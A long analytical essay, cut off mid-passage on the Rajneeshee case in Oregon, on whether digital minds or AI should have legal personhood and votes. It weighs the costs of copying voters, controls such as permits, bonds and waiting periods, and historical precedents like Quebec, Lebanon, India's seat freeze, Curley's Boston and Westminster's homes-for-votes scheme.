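No legal system treats AI as a person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that wherever the law has classed AI systems, it has classed them as objects. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but Chesterman regards this as a publicity stunt. He argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none is required to and none should do so for now.

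Several US states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Tennessee's bill passed by 26 votes to 6 in one chamber and 93 to 2 in the other, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Under the law, a "person" does not include artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine. Maynard's bill passed the Oklahoma House by 94 to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the state had adopted almost no AI rules and that he might bring some of his ideas back. The idea has support in both parties. In September a Democratic legislator in Kentucky proposed a similar law, partly to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

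Elections have played a small part in this. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems for public office. But states didn't need these laws to keep AI off the electoral roll, because only human citizens could vote in state and federal elections anyway.

Legal personhood and the vote are also separate questions. Alexander and colleagues distinguish the fictional personhood of corporations, which the law creates for convenience, from the legal identity of human beings, which the law recognises because of what they are. An AI system given fictional personhood so that it could sign contracts would gain no claim to vote, but if the state recognised it as having legal identity, denying it the vote would be much harder to defend. The legal scholar Jessica Berg, whose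 theory Kalantry adopts, would reserve natural personhood for biological humans who have been born. Under her theory, a conscious emulation could have only the lesser status of corporations, and the state could limit its rights to protect humans.

The state laws don't provide for such a being. According to The Regulatory Review, none of the laws or bills has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to review it as the science develops. The article recommends adding one or the other, and cites Britain, where a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience.

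*Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a paper published by Google DeepMind, argues that ongoing public deliberation should play a central part in handling deep disagreements about AI consciousness. That is a sensible way for humans to manage their disagreements, but only humans would have a vote at the end of it. If some digital minds qualified for a vote, humans would be deciding their claim without them, just as Stockholm's residents would have decided the commuters' claim in a referendum limited to residents.

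## What happens to one person, one vote when voters can be copied?

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the American legal scholar Ryan Calo (2015) imagined a machine that says it has become self-aware, and nobody can disprove it. The machine claims the right to copy itself, which is the only way it can reproduce, citing *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court described procreation as a basic civil right. Its copies then ask to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually to vote. If beings that can copy themselves without limit had the right both to do so and to vote, they would overwhelm the system of government. Calo called this the Copy or Vote Paradox and asked which of the two rights we would take away.

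He doubted at the time that AI would approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future. That doubt now looks less reasonable, but the paradox never depended on it. He argued that scholars who wrote about human-level AI tended to pick one manageable question and stop there.

Copies could shift political power even if they never got the vote, as long as the census counted them as residents. The United States divides House seats among the states by total population, including residents who can't vote. A state with many data centres could therefore gain seats, which would give its human voters more power in Congress.

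*Skinner* supports the machine's claim less well than it first seems to. The Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let the state sterilise some repeat offenders. A right not to be sterilised doesn't obviously include a right to reproduce at any speed and in any number, and courts have had little reason to consider the question because no human can reproduce that way. So the law may be able to limit the machine's copying without banning it.

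### The price of a vote

Suppose a digital mind with a vote copies itself once a day, and so does every copy. There are two minds after one day, 1,024 after ten and 67.1 million after 26, which is more than the electorate of a country with 50 million voters. Calo gave The Boston Globe (2017) the example of an AI that makes 10 million versions of itself every second. It would match that electorate in about five seconds.

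Copying the software might be that quick, but every running copy needs hardware. On day 26 alone, the lineage (the original mind and all copies descended from it) would need machines for another 33.6 million minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that manufacturers could expand hardware rapidly as long as the hardware's output covered the cost of making it. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *The Age of Em* that an economy of copied minds might double every month. At that pace, the 26 doublings would take a little over two years.

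A faction that wanted votes could rent existing data centres for the days around an election, though, instead of starting with a single machine. The main limit on its votes would then be its budget.

Copying gives votes a price. Suppose a faction trails by *m* votes, and making a copy, registering it and running it until the polls close costs *c*. The faction needs *m* + 1 copies that reliably vote for it, so winning costs *c* × (*m* + 1). At $100 per copy, a faction trailing by a million votes can win for about $100 million.

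Each net vote costs a sponsor more when copies are unreliable. If a copy costs *c* and supports its sponsor with probability *p*, it adds 2*p* − 1 votes to the margin on average, so each net vote costs *c* / (2*p* − 1). At $100 per copy, copies that split 60 to 40 would cost $500 per net vote, while copies of a committed supporter might cost barely more than $100. Converting an opponent moves the margin by two votes, so persuasion would be cheaper as long as a convert cost less than two copies.

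A two-thirds rule for constitutional amendments makes it more expensive to pass one by copying voters, but not unaffordable. If 27.5 million people favour an amendment and 22.5 million oppose it, the supporters need 17.5 million copies, at a cost of $1.75 billion. Blocking an amendment can be much cheaper. If 35 million people favour it and 15 million oppose it, the opponents could defeat it by adding slightly more than 2.5 million copies, for about $250 million.

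The figure of $100 is only an assumption. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for offering little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to sustain than humans. At $100,000 a copy, making up a million votes would cost $100 billion, which few factions could afford. But a copy that earned enough to support itself might cost its sponsor nothing. A company that ran 10 million copies to do accounting would also gain 10 million potential voters, all dependent on its hardware to stay alive.

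### When both sides copy

If one party buys votes in this way, its rival has a strong reason to do the same. Suppose one party can spend $1 billion and the other $600 million. At $100 per copy, they make 10 million and 6 million copies, so the richer party gains a net 4 million votes, enough to overturn any smaller lead its rival had among the original 50 million voters. If the rival had made no copies, the richer party could have gained the same advantage for $400 million. The other $1.2 billion the parties spend doesn't change the margin, but neither party can safely stop on its own.

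Each party would also want to make its copies after its rival, so that it could see the rival's total and add just enough to win. If the electoral roll closed at a fixed hour, neither could be sure of going last, so both would probably make more copies than they expected to need.

The copies would still exist after the election. If they were persons, deleting them would be killing them, and keeping them would give each party a bigger bloc of voters in the next election. Merging the copies might avoid this choice. In *Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used to collect suggestions, one commenter worried about people multiplying just before an election and merging again just after it.

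Everyone would still have one vote, but the original voters would decide the result only when the parties' budgets were nearly equal. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Both parties might welcome a ban on copying, since it would save them money, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

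### Change the vote or control the copying

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once anyone can manufacture dependable supporters for a cause in large numbers, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or control the creation of new minds. It could change the rule by dividing one vote among a mind's copies, weighting votes in some other way, or closing the electorate to newcomers.

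The problem could arise even without reliable copies or a plan to win an election. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds reproduced until they were an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over welfare payments and property.

One possible response is to accept this outcome. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Jeff Sebo considers a world in which 8 billion copies of one mind have as much voting power as everyone else combined. He argues that each copy matters as much as it would if it were the only one, just as a twin matters no less than an only child. He thinks we feel uncomfortable because our current institutions are poorly suited to the copies' moral significance. This argument is persuasive about the copies' worth, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma, because redesigning the institutions is one of the dilemma's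 two options.

Changing the voting rules wouldn't remove the need to control copying either. A trillion-dollar fund that paid 50 million people a basic income of $20,000 each could pay only about $8,500 each after 67 million copies joined. Bostrom and Shulman also want regulation for the sake of the new minds, since a company or a state may create them without the sympathy that parents usually feel. Some control over the creation of minds therefore seems likely whoever gets the vote, but it is less clear that the controls could be tight enough to protect elections on their own.

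### Permits and quotas

A government could require a permit for each new mind and limit the number it issued. In a country of 50 million voters, 500,000 permits a year would let the electorate grow by 1 per cent. That would protect most elections, but a faction that got nearly all the permits could still overturn a margin of 300,000 votes.

How the government distributes permits therefore matters as much as how many there are. An auction would again let people buy votes, though at a higher price. Giving everyone an equal share of permits would have much the same effect if people could sell them. Banning sales would be safer, because a faction would have to persuade hundreds of thousands of separate people to use their permits on its behalf.

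How much a limit on new minds restricts reproductive liberty depends on who wants to create them. A company has no right to a family, so a strict limit on companies takes little away from anyone. But an emulated woman who wanted one child of her own kind and lost the permit lottery every year would have a serious complaint. Exempting individuals, however, would tempt companies to act through them. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant mind could willingly copy itself into an enormous, exploited underclass.

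Some people would also make copies without a permit. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* predicted either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the government represses brutally because it would owe full rights to every copy it acknowledged. Neither outcome is inevitable if permits are easy to get and few people break the rules, but a tight quota makes both more likely.

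### Bonds

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators might have to post a bond large enough to meet a new mind's needs. The bond would mainly protect public funds and the mind itself, but it would also raise the price of a vote. If the bond were $50,000 and the creator got it back after a year, the creator would lose $2,500 in interest at 5 per cent. Making up a deficit of a million votes would then cost about $2.6 billion instead of $100 million, and the faction would have to tie up $50 billion for the year.

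A bond is easier to administer than most other controls because officials can check that the money is in an account, although they would still have to find creators who never paid. Its great weakness is that it restricts people according to their wealth. A billionaire could found a large lineage, while a poor emulation could not afford to make even one copy. A bond would therefore stop ordinary campaigns from creating copies to win elections, but not the richest ones.

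### Waiting periods

A new mind could also be required to wait before voting. Participants in *Ideas wanted* compared this to childhood, since parents may have children and teach them their values, but the children can't vote for 18 years. The wait would have to be measured in calendar time, because a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 18 years in less than a week.

A waiting period would stop a faction from making voters in the last month of a campaign. The faction would have to pay for them years ahead, without knowing which issues or candidates they would vote on, and its rivals would have time to respond. One objection in *Ideas wanted* was that people could design copies not to diverge from the original, so the copies might still hold exactly the same opinions when the wait ended.

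The wait might also be very cheap. According to the website of *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an emulated mind is probably proportional to its speed, down to about a millionth of human speed. At that speed, a copy would experience 18 calendar years as less than ten minutes, and running it for the whole period would cost about as much as running it for ten minutes at human speed. A law could close this loophole by also requiring the copy to experience a minimum amount of time, which would make waiting expensive again.

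This control leaves people free to reproduce, so the burden falls on the new minds. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35, and Calo asked whether a robot with adult-level consciousness from the start would have to wait that long to run. Children wait to vote mainly because they lack political judgment, but a copy of a competent adult would have that judgment at once. Shulman and Bostrom also think owners might routinely delete digital minds and replace them with newer ones. Minds that lived for only a few weeks would never vote, however many there were, and a long wait could create a permanent class of adults without a vote.

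### Penalties for illegal copying

Permits and bonds need to be backed by penalties. Fines and prison might deter a human campaign manager but do little to deter a mind that cared only about its cause. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that where minds are willing to sacrifice themselves, the law may have to target the group's goals or the minds' creators.

One participant in *Ideas wanted* proposed that anyone who made an illegal copy of themselves should have to transfer their property and rights to the copy. Another replied that an emulation has no reason to care more about the original than about the copy, so the transfer might not feel like a loss. If the offender made 100 copies, each might receive a hundredth of a vote and too little property to live on.

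Taking votes away from illegally made copies would remove the reason for making them, but it would also punish the copies for something they didn't choose. If officials discovered the fraud only after the election, the new majority might already control the government and could legalise itself, so officials would have to block these votes at registration. They should also never automatically take the vote from a whole lineage (an original and all its copies), because a thief could copy a stolen mind thousands of times, and the innocent original would then lose the vote.

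### Who inspects the computers?

Permits, bonds and penalties require officials to know which minds exist. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, even if that means monitoring private computers. They are also concerned about abuse, since someone could imprison or torture a digital mind on a home computer without neighbours noticing.

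Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as an inspector. It would have full access to a computer, report whether it found a crime and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. This would keep the owner's private information from leaking, but somebody would still have to decide which computers to inspect and what counted as a crime. A governing party could send the inspectors to its rivals' data centres in the month before an election. Bostrom and Shulman also acknowledge that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Inspecting only the largest data centres might not be enough, because slow minds need less processing power.

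A government that only wanted to protect elections could be much less intrusive. It could refuse to register any mind as a voter without a verified record of who made it and when. Unregistered copies on a private computer would then have no effect on the result, so nobody would need to search for them to protect the election. But some minds with a good claim to vote would never get a vote, perhaps because their creators had hidden them.

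### A baby every few minutes

Shulman and Bostrom test whether such limits are fair by imagining that humans could pour garden waste into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. A parent who had one every five minutes would have about 105,000 children a year. They think societies would restrict reproduction, because otherwise some people would create children they could not support and quickly bankrupt any welfare system. They argue that if we would accept such limits for humans with this ability, we may accept similar limits for digital minds that have it.

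The test is useful because it bases the restriction on what a being can do, regardless of what it is made of. It shows fairly convincingly that reproductive liberty has limits. But for voting, the babies are a weaker comparison than the human duplicates Shulman and Bostrom discuss next, because a duplicate of an adult could vote immediately, while a baby needs years of care and couldn't vote until it grew up.

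The test is also a reason to write the law in general terms, for example by forbidding anyone, human or digital, to create more than one new person a year. This would restrict few humans. But it would do little to protect elections, because each copy could start copying itself at once. The lineage would double every year and still pass 50 million in 26 years. A rule strict enough to prevent that would have to limit the total number of descendants, and many human grandparents would break it if it applied to them. An effective limit may therefore have to treat digital minds differently, and its defenders should say so openly.

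### The likeness to older restrictions

Many governments have restricted the reproduction of people they despised or feared, and the law in *Skinner* was one example. One participant in *Ideas wanted* compared copying to one ethnic group reproducing faster than its neighbours, but 1,000 times faster, and added that people already kill each other over the slow version. Shulman and Bostrom themselves ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

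The comparison is fair as a warning, but human groups differ only modestly in how fast they reproduce, and none can produce millions of adult voters in a month. A limit on mass copying would respond to an ability that digital minds would really have, and it could still let each one have a few descendants. A complete ban on digital reproduction would be much harder to defend, since Shulman and Bostrom's test gives no reason to stop someone who wants a single child.

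The motive for a limit matters too. The aim of stopping factions from buying elections applies whichever side the copies support. The aim of keeping humans in the majority forever is closer to that of earlier governments that feared another group would outnumber their own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, warns that some rights for digital people could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. That is a reason to grant rights carefully, but people in power have often made the same argument about groups they wanted to exclude.

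Humans would probably set the first limits while digital minds had no vote. The median expert forecast in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) was that 30 per cent of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm. Legislators would then risk little by making the limits too harsh. If they tolerated copying while the copies supported them, and called it dangerous only after the copies changed sides, the comparison with the older restrictions would be hard to rebut.

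## Do votes gained through births set a precedent?

Democracies let groups gain power by having more children. A religious community with large families can double its share of the vote within a lifetime. Its rivals may resent this, but they rarely call it cheating or propose that the children should never vote. Someone who wanted to create digital minds might reasonably ask why democracies shouldn't also tolerate votes gained that way.

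Unlike copying, births are slow and expensive, and millions of separate households decide on them. A child has to wait about 18 years to vote, and by then may reject much of what the parents believe. Some of these differences may make votes gained through births fair, while others may only make them less alarming to whoever is in power.

### How a small minority can catch up

Suppose 10 people in a population of 100 belong to a minority. Minority couples have six children each, so each generation of the minority is three times as large as the one before. Majority couples have two children each, so the majority stays at 90. The minority grows to 30 in the next generation and 90 in the one after that, which raises its share of the population from 10 per cent to 25 and then to 50.

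If a generation is 30 years, this takes about 60 years. Elections would reflect the change somewhat later, because voters from earlier generations would still be alive. If a digital mind and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, their number would triple in less than two days.

The example also assumes that every child stays in the group and votes with it, which real children often don't.

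### How often children keep their parents' politics

Teenagers mostly share their parents' political and religious loyalties. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* draws on a 2019 survey of 1,811 pairs of parents and children aged 13 to 17. Counting those who only leaned towards a party, 81 per cent of Republican parents and 89 per cent of Democratic parents had a teenager who favoured the same party. The rates for religion were similar, at 82 per cent for Protestants and 81 per cent for Catholics. Deseret News reported a later survey in which nearly nine in ten teenagers with a party supported the same one as their parents, but more than half of the teenagers had no party.

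These teenagers mostly still lived at home. In a separate survey of adults, Pew found that 79 per cent of those raised Protestant were still Protestant, but only 62 per cent of those raised Catholic were still Catholic.

Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, found much weaker inheritance for politics. They used two sets of American family surveys, one from 1988 and the other from 2006 and 2008, which asked children for their own party and the party they thought their parents supported. Only 46 to 49 per cent of the children both knew a parent's affiliation and shared it. In the more recent surveys, 18 per cent knew their mother's affiliation and rejected it, and 20 per cent adopted one they wrongly believed was hers. The remaining 13 per cent were wrong about their mother's affiliation and rejected what they thought it was, so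 some of them may have matched her by accident. Even if they all did, at most about 62 per cent of the children shared their mother's affiliation.

This is well below Pew's figures, partly because Ojeda and Hatemi counted supporting neither party as a separate position, which gave children another way to differ from their parents. Also, many of the children were adults. Hatemi told Penn State that children "are not simply carbon copies of their parents".

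Trying harder to pass on their religion doesn't seem to help parents much. Pew found that 70 per cent of white evangelical parents thought it extremely or very important that their children share their religious beliefs, compared with 8 per cent of parents with no religion. Yet the evangelical parents were no more successful at passing on their views. Marrying outside the group matters more. Among adults raised by one Protestant and one Catholic, 38 per cent were Protestant, 29 per cent were Catholic and 26 per cent had no religion.

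Losses on this scale greatly slow a minority's growth. If 80 per cent of each generation stayed in the group and the rest joined the majority, the minority in the example would reach 34 per cent after two generations instead of 50. If only 62 per cent stayed, it would reach 22 per cent.

They also make children an expensive way to buy votes. If children's votes split 60 to 40 in favour of their parents' side, the parents would need five children to gain one net vote. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend about $234,000 raising a child born in 2015, so the net vote would cost nearly $1.2 million.

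### Quebec, Northern Ireland and Israel

In Quebec, priests and nationalists once praised large families as the "revenge of the cradles", which would make up for Britain's conquest of New France in the eighteenth century. Large families did offset heavy immigration, and people of French origin made up about 31 per cent of Canada's population in both 1871 and 1951. But Quebec's couples then chose to have fewer children, and the average per woman fell from nearly four in the late 1950s to less than 1.4 in 1987. The Church and the nationalists could do little to prevent it.

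Northern Ireland began in 1921 with about two Protestants for every Catholic. In the 2021 census, 45.7 per cent of people were Catholic or had a Catholic upbringing, against 43.5 per cent from Protestant and other Christian backgrounds. The change took a century, and births, emigration and loss of faith all contributed to it. It has had less effect on elections than either side once expected. Nationalist parties, whose voters are mostly from Catholic backgrounds, won 42 of 108 seats in the Northern Ireland Assembly in 1998 and 35 of 90 in 2022, which is 39 per cent in both cases. Parties that are neither nationalist nor unionist gained ground over the same period.

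The Haredim, Israel's strictly Orthodox Jews, come closest to the worked example. Haredi women have more than six children on average, and most of the children stay in the community. The Israel Democracy Institute put the Haredim at about 14 per cent of Israel's population in 2024, up from about 10 per cent in 2009. Yet the two main Haredi parties won 18 of the 120 seats in parliament in 2022, fewer than the 22 they had won in 1999. One of them, Shas, also relies on non-Haredi voters, whose support rises and falls. Many Haredim are still too young to vote, so their power will probably grow even if their birth rate drops.

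Israelis argue fiercely about the Haredim's exemption from military service and the public money that supports their schools and families. They rarely suggest that Haredi children should have less of a vote when they grow up. Israel's other voters can foresee growth in the Haredi share of the electorate decades ahead, which gives them time to try to settle these disputes or win over some of the children.

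### Lebanon stops counting

Some countries have refused to let births shift power between groups. Lebanon held its last official census in 1932, when Christians were slightly more than half the population. Its leaders later divided the highest offices by religion, so that the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians held six seats in parliament for every five Muslims held.

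Muslims had higher birth rates and Christians emigrated in larger numbers, so a new census would have undermined the arrangement, and no government has held one. Muslim demands for a larger share of power were among the causes of the civil war that began in 1975, and the 1989 agreement that helped end it gave the two religions equal numbers of seats. Most estimates now put Christians well below half of the population.

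Lebanon's quotas protect communities that fear domination, a serious purpose given the country's history. But avoiding a census hides how unequal individual votes have become and leaves everyone without agreed facts from which to negotiate a better arrangement.

### India's frozen seats

India's constitution requires each state's seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, to match its share of the population, with an adjustment after every census. In 1976, an amendment froze the seat allocation at 1971 population shares until after the 2001 census. Patel (2026), in *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*, explains that national policy asked states to slow population growth, and the freeze kept states that succeeded from losing seats to those that didn't. In 2001, another amendment extended the freeze to the first census after 2026.

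The states then grew at very different rates. *Delimitation After Defeat* (Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina, 2026) reports that since 1971 the population has grown by about 215 per cent in Bihar, in the north, and by 70 per cent in Kerala, in the south. If India allocated its present 543 seats by projected 2026 population, Uttar Pradesh would gain 11 and Bihar 9, while Tamil Nadu would lose 10 and Kerala 6. Southerners argue that they did what the country asked of them, and that their richer states already help pay for the poorer northern ones.

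The inequality looks different if we count voters instead of residents. *India's Emerging Crisis of Representation* (Vaishnav and Hintson, 2019) found that a member of parliament from Uttar Pradesh represented nearly 3 million people on average, compared with 1.8 million in Tamil Nadu. But the two states had similar numbers of registered voters per seat, and in 2014 slightly more people per seat voted in Tamil Nadu. One reason is that 43 per cent of people in Uttar Pradesh were under 18, against 29 per cent in Tamil Nadu. Seats based on population would therefore give the adults of Uttar Pradesh extra power because of children who can't yet vote.

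In April 2026, the government proposed to enlarge the Lok Sabha to as many as 850 seats and to use recent census figures to divide them. Ministers promised that every state would keep its share, but Tillin and colleagues point out that the bill did not guarantee this. According to a column in Deccan Herald, enlarging the house by half and dividing seats by the 2011 census would give Uttar Pradesh 53 more seats and Tamil Nadu 9. The vote was 298 to 230 in favour, which left the bill 54 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

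The government returned in November with a bill that gives every state 50 per cent more seats and extends the freeze on their shares to 2051. The lower house passed it on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, according to ABC News' *India's lower house passes landmark legislation to expand Parliament* (2026). The upper house followed two days later by 177 to 65, with support from two of Tamil Nadu's regional parties, the DMK and the AIADMK. The TVK, which governs the state, accused the DMK of compromising its ideology. At least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must still ratify the bill, but the ruling alliance governs 20 states, according to Sultan's *Delimitation Bill gets Parliament nod* (2026). The opposition now mainly objects that the government could redraw constituencies within states to its own advantage.

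The south has therefore probably kept its position for another 25 years. The law minister's figures, in Prokerala's *Delimitation seeks to maintain the current ratio of seats among states* (2026), show the five southern states going from 129 of 543 seats to 195 of 816, just under 24 per cent in both cases. India could instead have chosen a house of 848, which Vaishnav and Hintson calculated could match the projected 2026 population without any state losing a seat. However, Kerala's 20 seats would have fallen from 3.7 per cent of the house to 2.4 per cent, reducing the state's influence.

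By 2051, the division of seats between states will rest on a count taken 80 years earlier. Everyone keeps their vote under the freeze, but a citizen's representation depends on how many children other people in the same state had. The freeze was always a doubtful incentive, since few couples can have thought about parliamentary seats when deciding whether to have another child. Its best defence today is that the states have built their union around these shares and that many of the people who lose by them have agreed to keep them. At least 234 of the 363 votes for the new bill came from outside the five southern states, although party discipline may explain many of those votes.

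### Letting parents vote for their children

Dividing seats by population gives extra power to all the adults who live near children. In 1986, the demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving that power to parents instead, by letting them cast a vote for each child until the child comes of age. He hoped that governments in countries with low birth rates would then give families more attention. Members of the German parliament introduced motions for such a scheme in 2003 and 2008, and Hungary's government considered extra votes for mothers while writing its 2011 constitution, but neither country adopted the idea.

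The case for Demeny voting is that children have a great deal at stake in politics, often for longer than anyone else, and nobody votes on their behalf. As populations age, elections may increasingly favour the old. Parents, though imperfect trustees, already make most other important decisions for their children.

Critics object that parents would simply have more votes than other adults. A couple with four children would cast six votes and their childless neighbours two. Defenders say that the extra votes belong to the children, but this is hard to maintain when the parents decide how to use them and nobody can check whether they had the children in mind. Parents would probably also cast some teenagers' votes for parties the teenagers don't support. In Pew's survey, 11 to 19 per cent of teenagers with partisan parents didn't share their parents' party. Lowering the voting age would serve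 16-year-olds better, though it would do nothing for infants. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to spread children's share of the vote over the whole electorate would include infants without rewarding anyone for having children.

Demeny voting also removes two of the main limits on gaining power through births: the long wait before children can vote, and their freedom to vote differently from their parents. In the earlier example, the minority's 10 adults have 30 children and the majority's 90 adults have 90. The minority would immediately hold 40 of 220 votes, or 18 per cent instead of 10, and none of the children could vote against their parents.

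Letting parents vote on behalf of their children might be tolerable, because no parent could have more than a handful of extra votes. If the same rule applied to digital minds, a company that ran ten million immature ones could claim ten million votes as their guardian, whether or not those minds agreed with it.

### Which differences matter

We can test whether each difference between births and copying matters by changing it while holding the others fixed. Speed seems to matter less than we might expect. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to most women over 30 and to millions of men who had lacked it, and its electorate grew from fewer than 8 million people to more than 21 million. That was far faster than any baby boom, yet few people today think it was unfair to the existing voters. Slow change is valuable because it gives a society time to adapt, but new voters don't lose their claim to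 a vote by arriving all at once.

The high cost of having children doesn't make it fair to gain votes through births either. If votes are for sale, raising the price only reduces the number of people who can buy them. The biological limit on births matters more because it is roughly the same for rich and poor couples, so a billionaire can't have a million children. The 18-year wait before children can vote has a different purpose, which is to let them develop political judgment.

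A ruler could take in 100,000 orphans, bring them up in barracks and teach them to vote for him. This would be slow and costly, and the orphans would have to wait 18 years like everyone else. It still looks like cheating, because one person decided how many voters there would be and did his best to decide how they would vote. Ordinary births are different because millions of people decide separately whether to have children, and the children decide for themselves how to vote. These two features, together with the child's own claim to a vote, seem to be the main reasons why gaining votes through births is acceptable.

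The orphans would have that claim too. A decent government would close the barracks and expose the orphans to other opinions, but it would have no good reason to take away their votes. So the precedent of births gives some support to letting qualified digital minds vote, provided that many independent people create them, in numbers that don't depend on wealth, and that the minds can come to disagree with their makers. It gives no support to a company or party that wants to produce a loyal bloc of voters. But if such a bloc already exists, its creator's wrongdoing would not by itself cancel the voters' claim.

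## What happened when politicians changed the electorate on purpose?

Demographic engineering means deliberately changing the make-up of a population for political advantage. A politician can move supporters into a place or drive opponents out. A government can also change the electorate without moving anybody, by granting citizenship to people who are likely to support it or withholding citizenship from people who aren't. For example, separatists accused Canada of rushing through citizenship ceremonies before Quebec's 1995 referendum, and Kuwait has kept many long-settled residents from becoming citizens.

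### Driving opponents out

Mayors usually want their city to prosper, if only for the tax revenue, but Glaeser and Shleifer (2005), in *The Curley Effect*, work out when a mayor can gain by making it poorer. They named the effect after James Michael Curley, who won four terms as mayor of Boston in the first half of the twentieth century. His voters were the city's poor Irish, and he openly wished that its richer Protestants of English descent would leave.

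In their model, a city has two groups, and the mayor belongs to one of them. He takes an amount *q* from each member of the other group and gives the money to his own group. If the other group has *p* members for each member of his, and a fraction *s* of the money is left after the transfer, each member of his group receives *s* × *p* × *q*. Voters care about what his policies have done for them, but they also prefer a mayor from their own group. The tax therefore loses him some votes among the people who pay it, but it also makes some of them move away.

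Suppose 40 Irish and 60 English voters live in the city, and the mayor has the support of 80 per cent of the Irish and 20 per cent of the English. He gets 44 votes out of 100 and loses. He then taxes the English so heavily that 40 of them leave and his support among those who stay falls to 10 per cent. He now wins with 34 votes out of 60, 32 from the Irish and 2 from the English, although he has ten fewer votes than before.

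The strategy works best when people can leave easily, when voters care a great deal about group identity, and when the transfers don't waste too much money. In this model, the harmful policy is also more attractive to rulers who expect to stay for decades. Economists have often argued the opposite, that subjects' freedom to leave restrains bad rulers and that rulers who expect a long tenure will look after the place. The mayor's own supporters may end up worse off too, because their wages can fall when the people they worked alongside leave.

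The historical evidence fits the model only loosely. Boston's population grew by 19.5 per cent between 1910 and 1950, about half the rate of Massachusetts as a whole. But streetcars and then cars were drawing richer families to the suburbs anyway, and Curley lost more mayoral elections than he won. Boston elected its last mayor from the old Protestant elite in 1925, so he later lost to other kinds of candidate, against whom an exodus of Protestants helped him less.

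Glaeser and Shleifer's second case is Detroit, where Coleman Young won the 1973 mayoral election by four percentage points, with voting split almost entirely by race, and became the city's first Black mayor. He never again won by less than 12 points. Between 1970 and 1990, the Black share of the city's population rose from 43.7 to 75.7 per cent, and unemployment doubled. But Young always said he favoured integration, and Glaeser and Shleifer admit they can't be sure he meant to drive white residents out. Robert Mugabe's intentions in Zimbabwe were much clearer. After he lost a constitutional referendum in 2000, his supporters seized 1,500 white-owned farms, and he offered to show white Zimbabweans "the exit". They were by then less than 1 per cent of the population, so he had more to gain from removing their money and influence than their votes.

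A court would find it hard to stop a mayor like Curley, since nobody is forced to leave and each of his budgets may be legal. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that term limits would help, as would letting a wider electorate make some decisions. They also think size may have protected New York, which covered 303 square miles to Boston's 48, because it was much harder to move out and keep a job in the city.

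### Homes for votes in Westminster

In 1986, the Conservatives nearly lost control of Westminster City Council in central London. Early the next year, the council's leader, Shirley Porter, and a few colleagues chose eight "key wards" and set a target of 2,200 more Conservative supporters in them. The council would sell many of the council flats that fell vacant there instead of letting them to new tenants, because owners were more likely to vote Conservative. *Magill v. Porter* (2001), the judgment of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, records that phrases such as "new residents" and "more electors" in the council's papers were often euphemisms for potential Conservative voters.

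The Conservatives won comfortably in 1990. No one can say how much the sales contributed, because the ballot is secret and Westminster also had one of the lowest local taxes in the country.

The council's auditor, John Magill, found that Porter and her deputy, David Weeks, had cost the council about £31 million through wilful misconduct, according to the case note *Wilful Misconduct* (2002). The courts disagreed about his finding. In 1999, two appeal judges held that the sales policy was lawful despite its electoral motive, The Independent reported. Their view has some merit, because selling council homes was national policy and politicians always hope their policies will win votes.

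The House of Lords overruled them in December 2001. It accepted that councillors may hope their decisions win votes, but held that they must use a public power for the purpose Parliament granted it for. Porter's group had chosen where to sell homes based on where the party needed votes. Lord Bingham called this "a deliberate, blatant and dishonest misuse of public power", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Westminster district audit case generally applicable legal principles*. Porter and Weeks again faced a bill of £27 million, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor wins Dame Shirley fight* (2001). Porter settled for about £12 million in 2004.

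The judgment probably deterred other councils, but it came 11 years after the election that the scheme was meant to win. The buyers kept their homes and their votes, which seems right, since they lived in Westminster and had done nothing wrong. The families waiting for a council home had the best complaint, because the council sold flats it could have let to them.

### Busing voters into Oregon

From 1982, dozens of followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh moved to the tiny Oregon town of Antelope, outvoted the original residents and renamed it Rajneesh, according to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*. The group then tried to win control of the surrounding Wasco County, which had only about 12,000 registered voters, in the November 1984 election.

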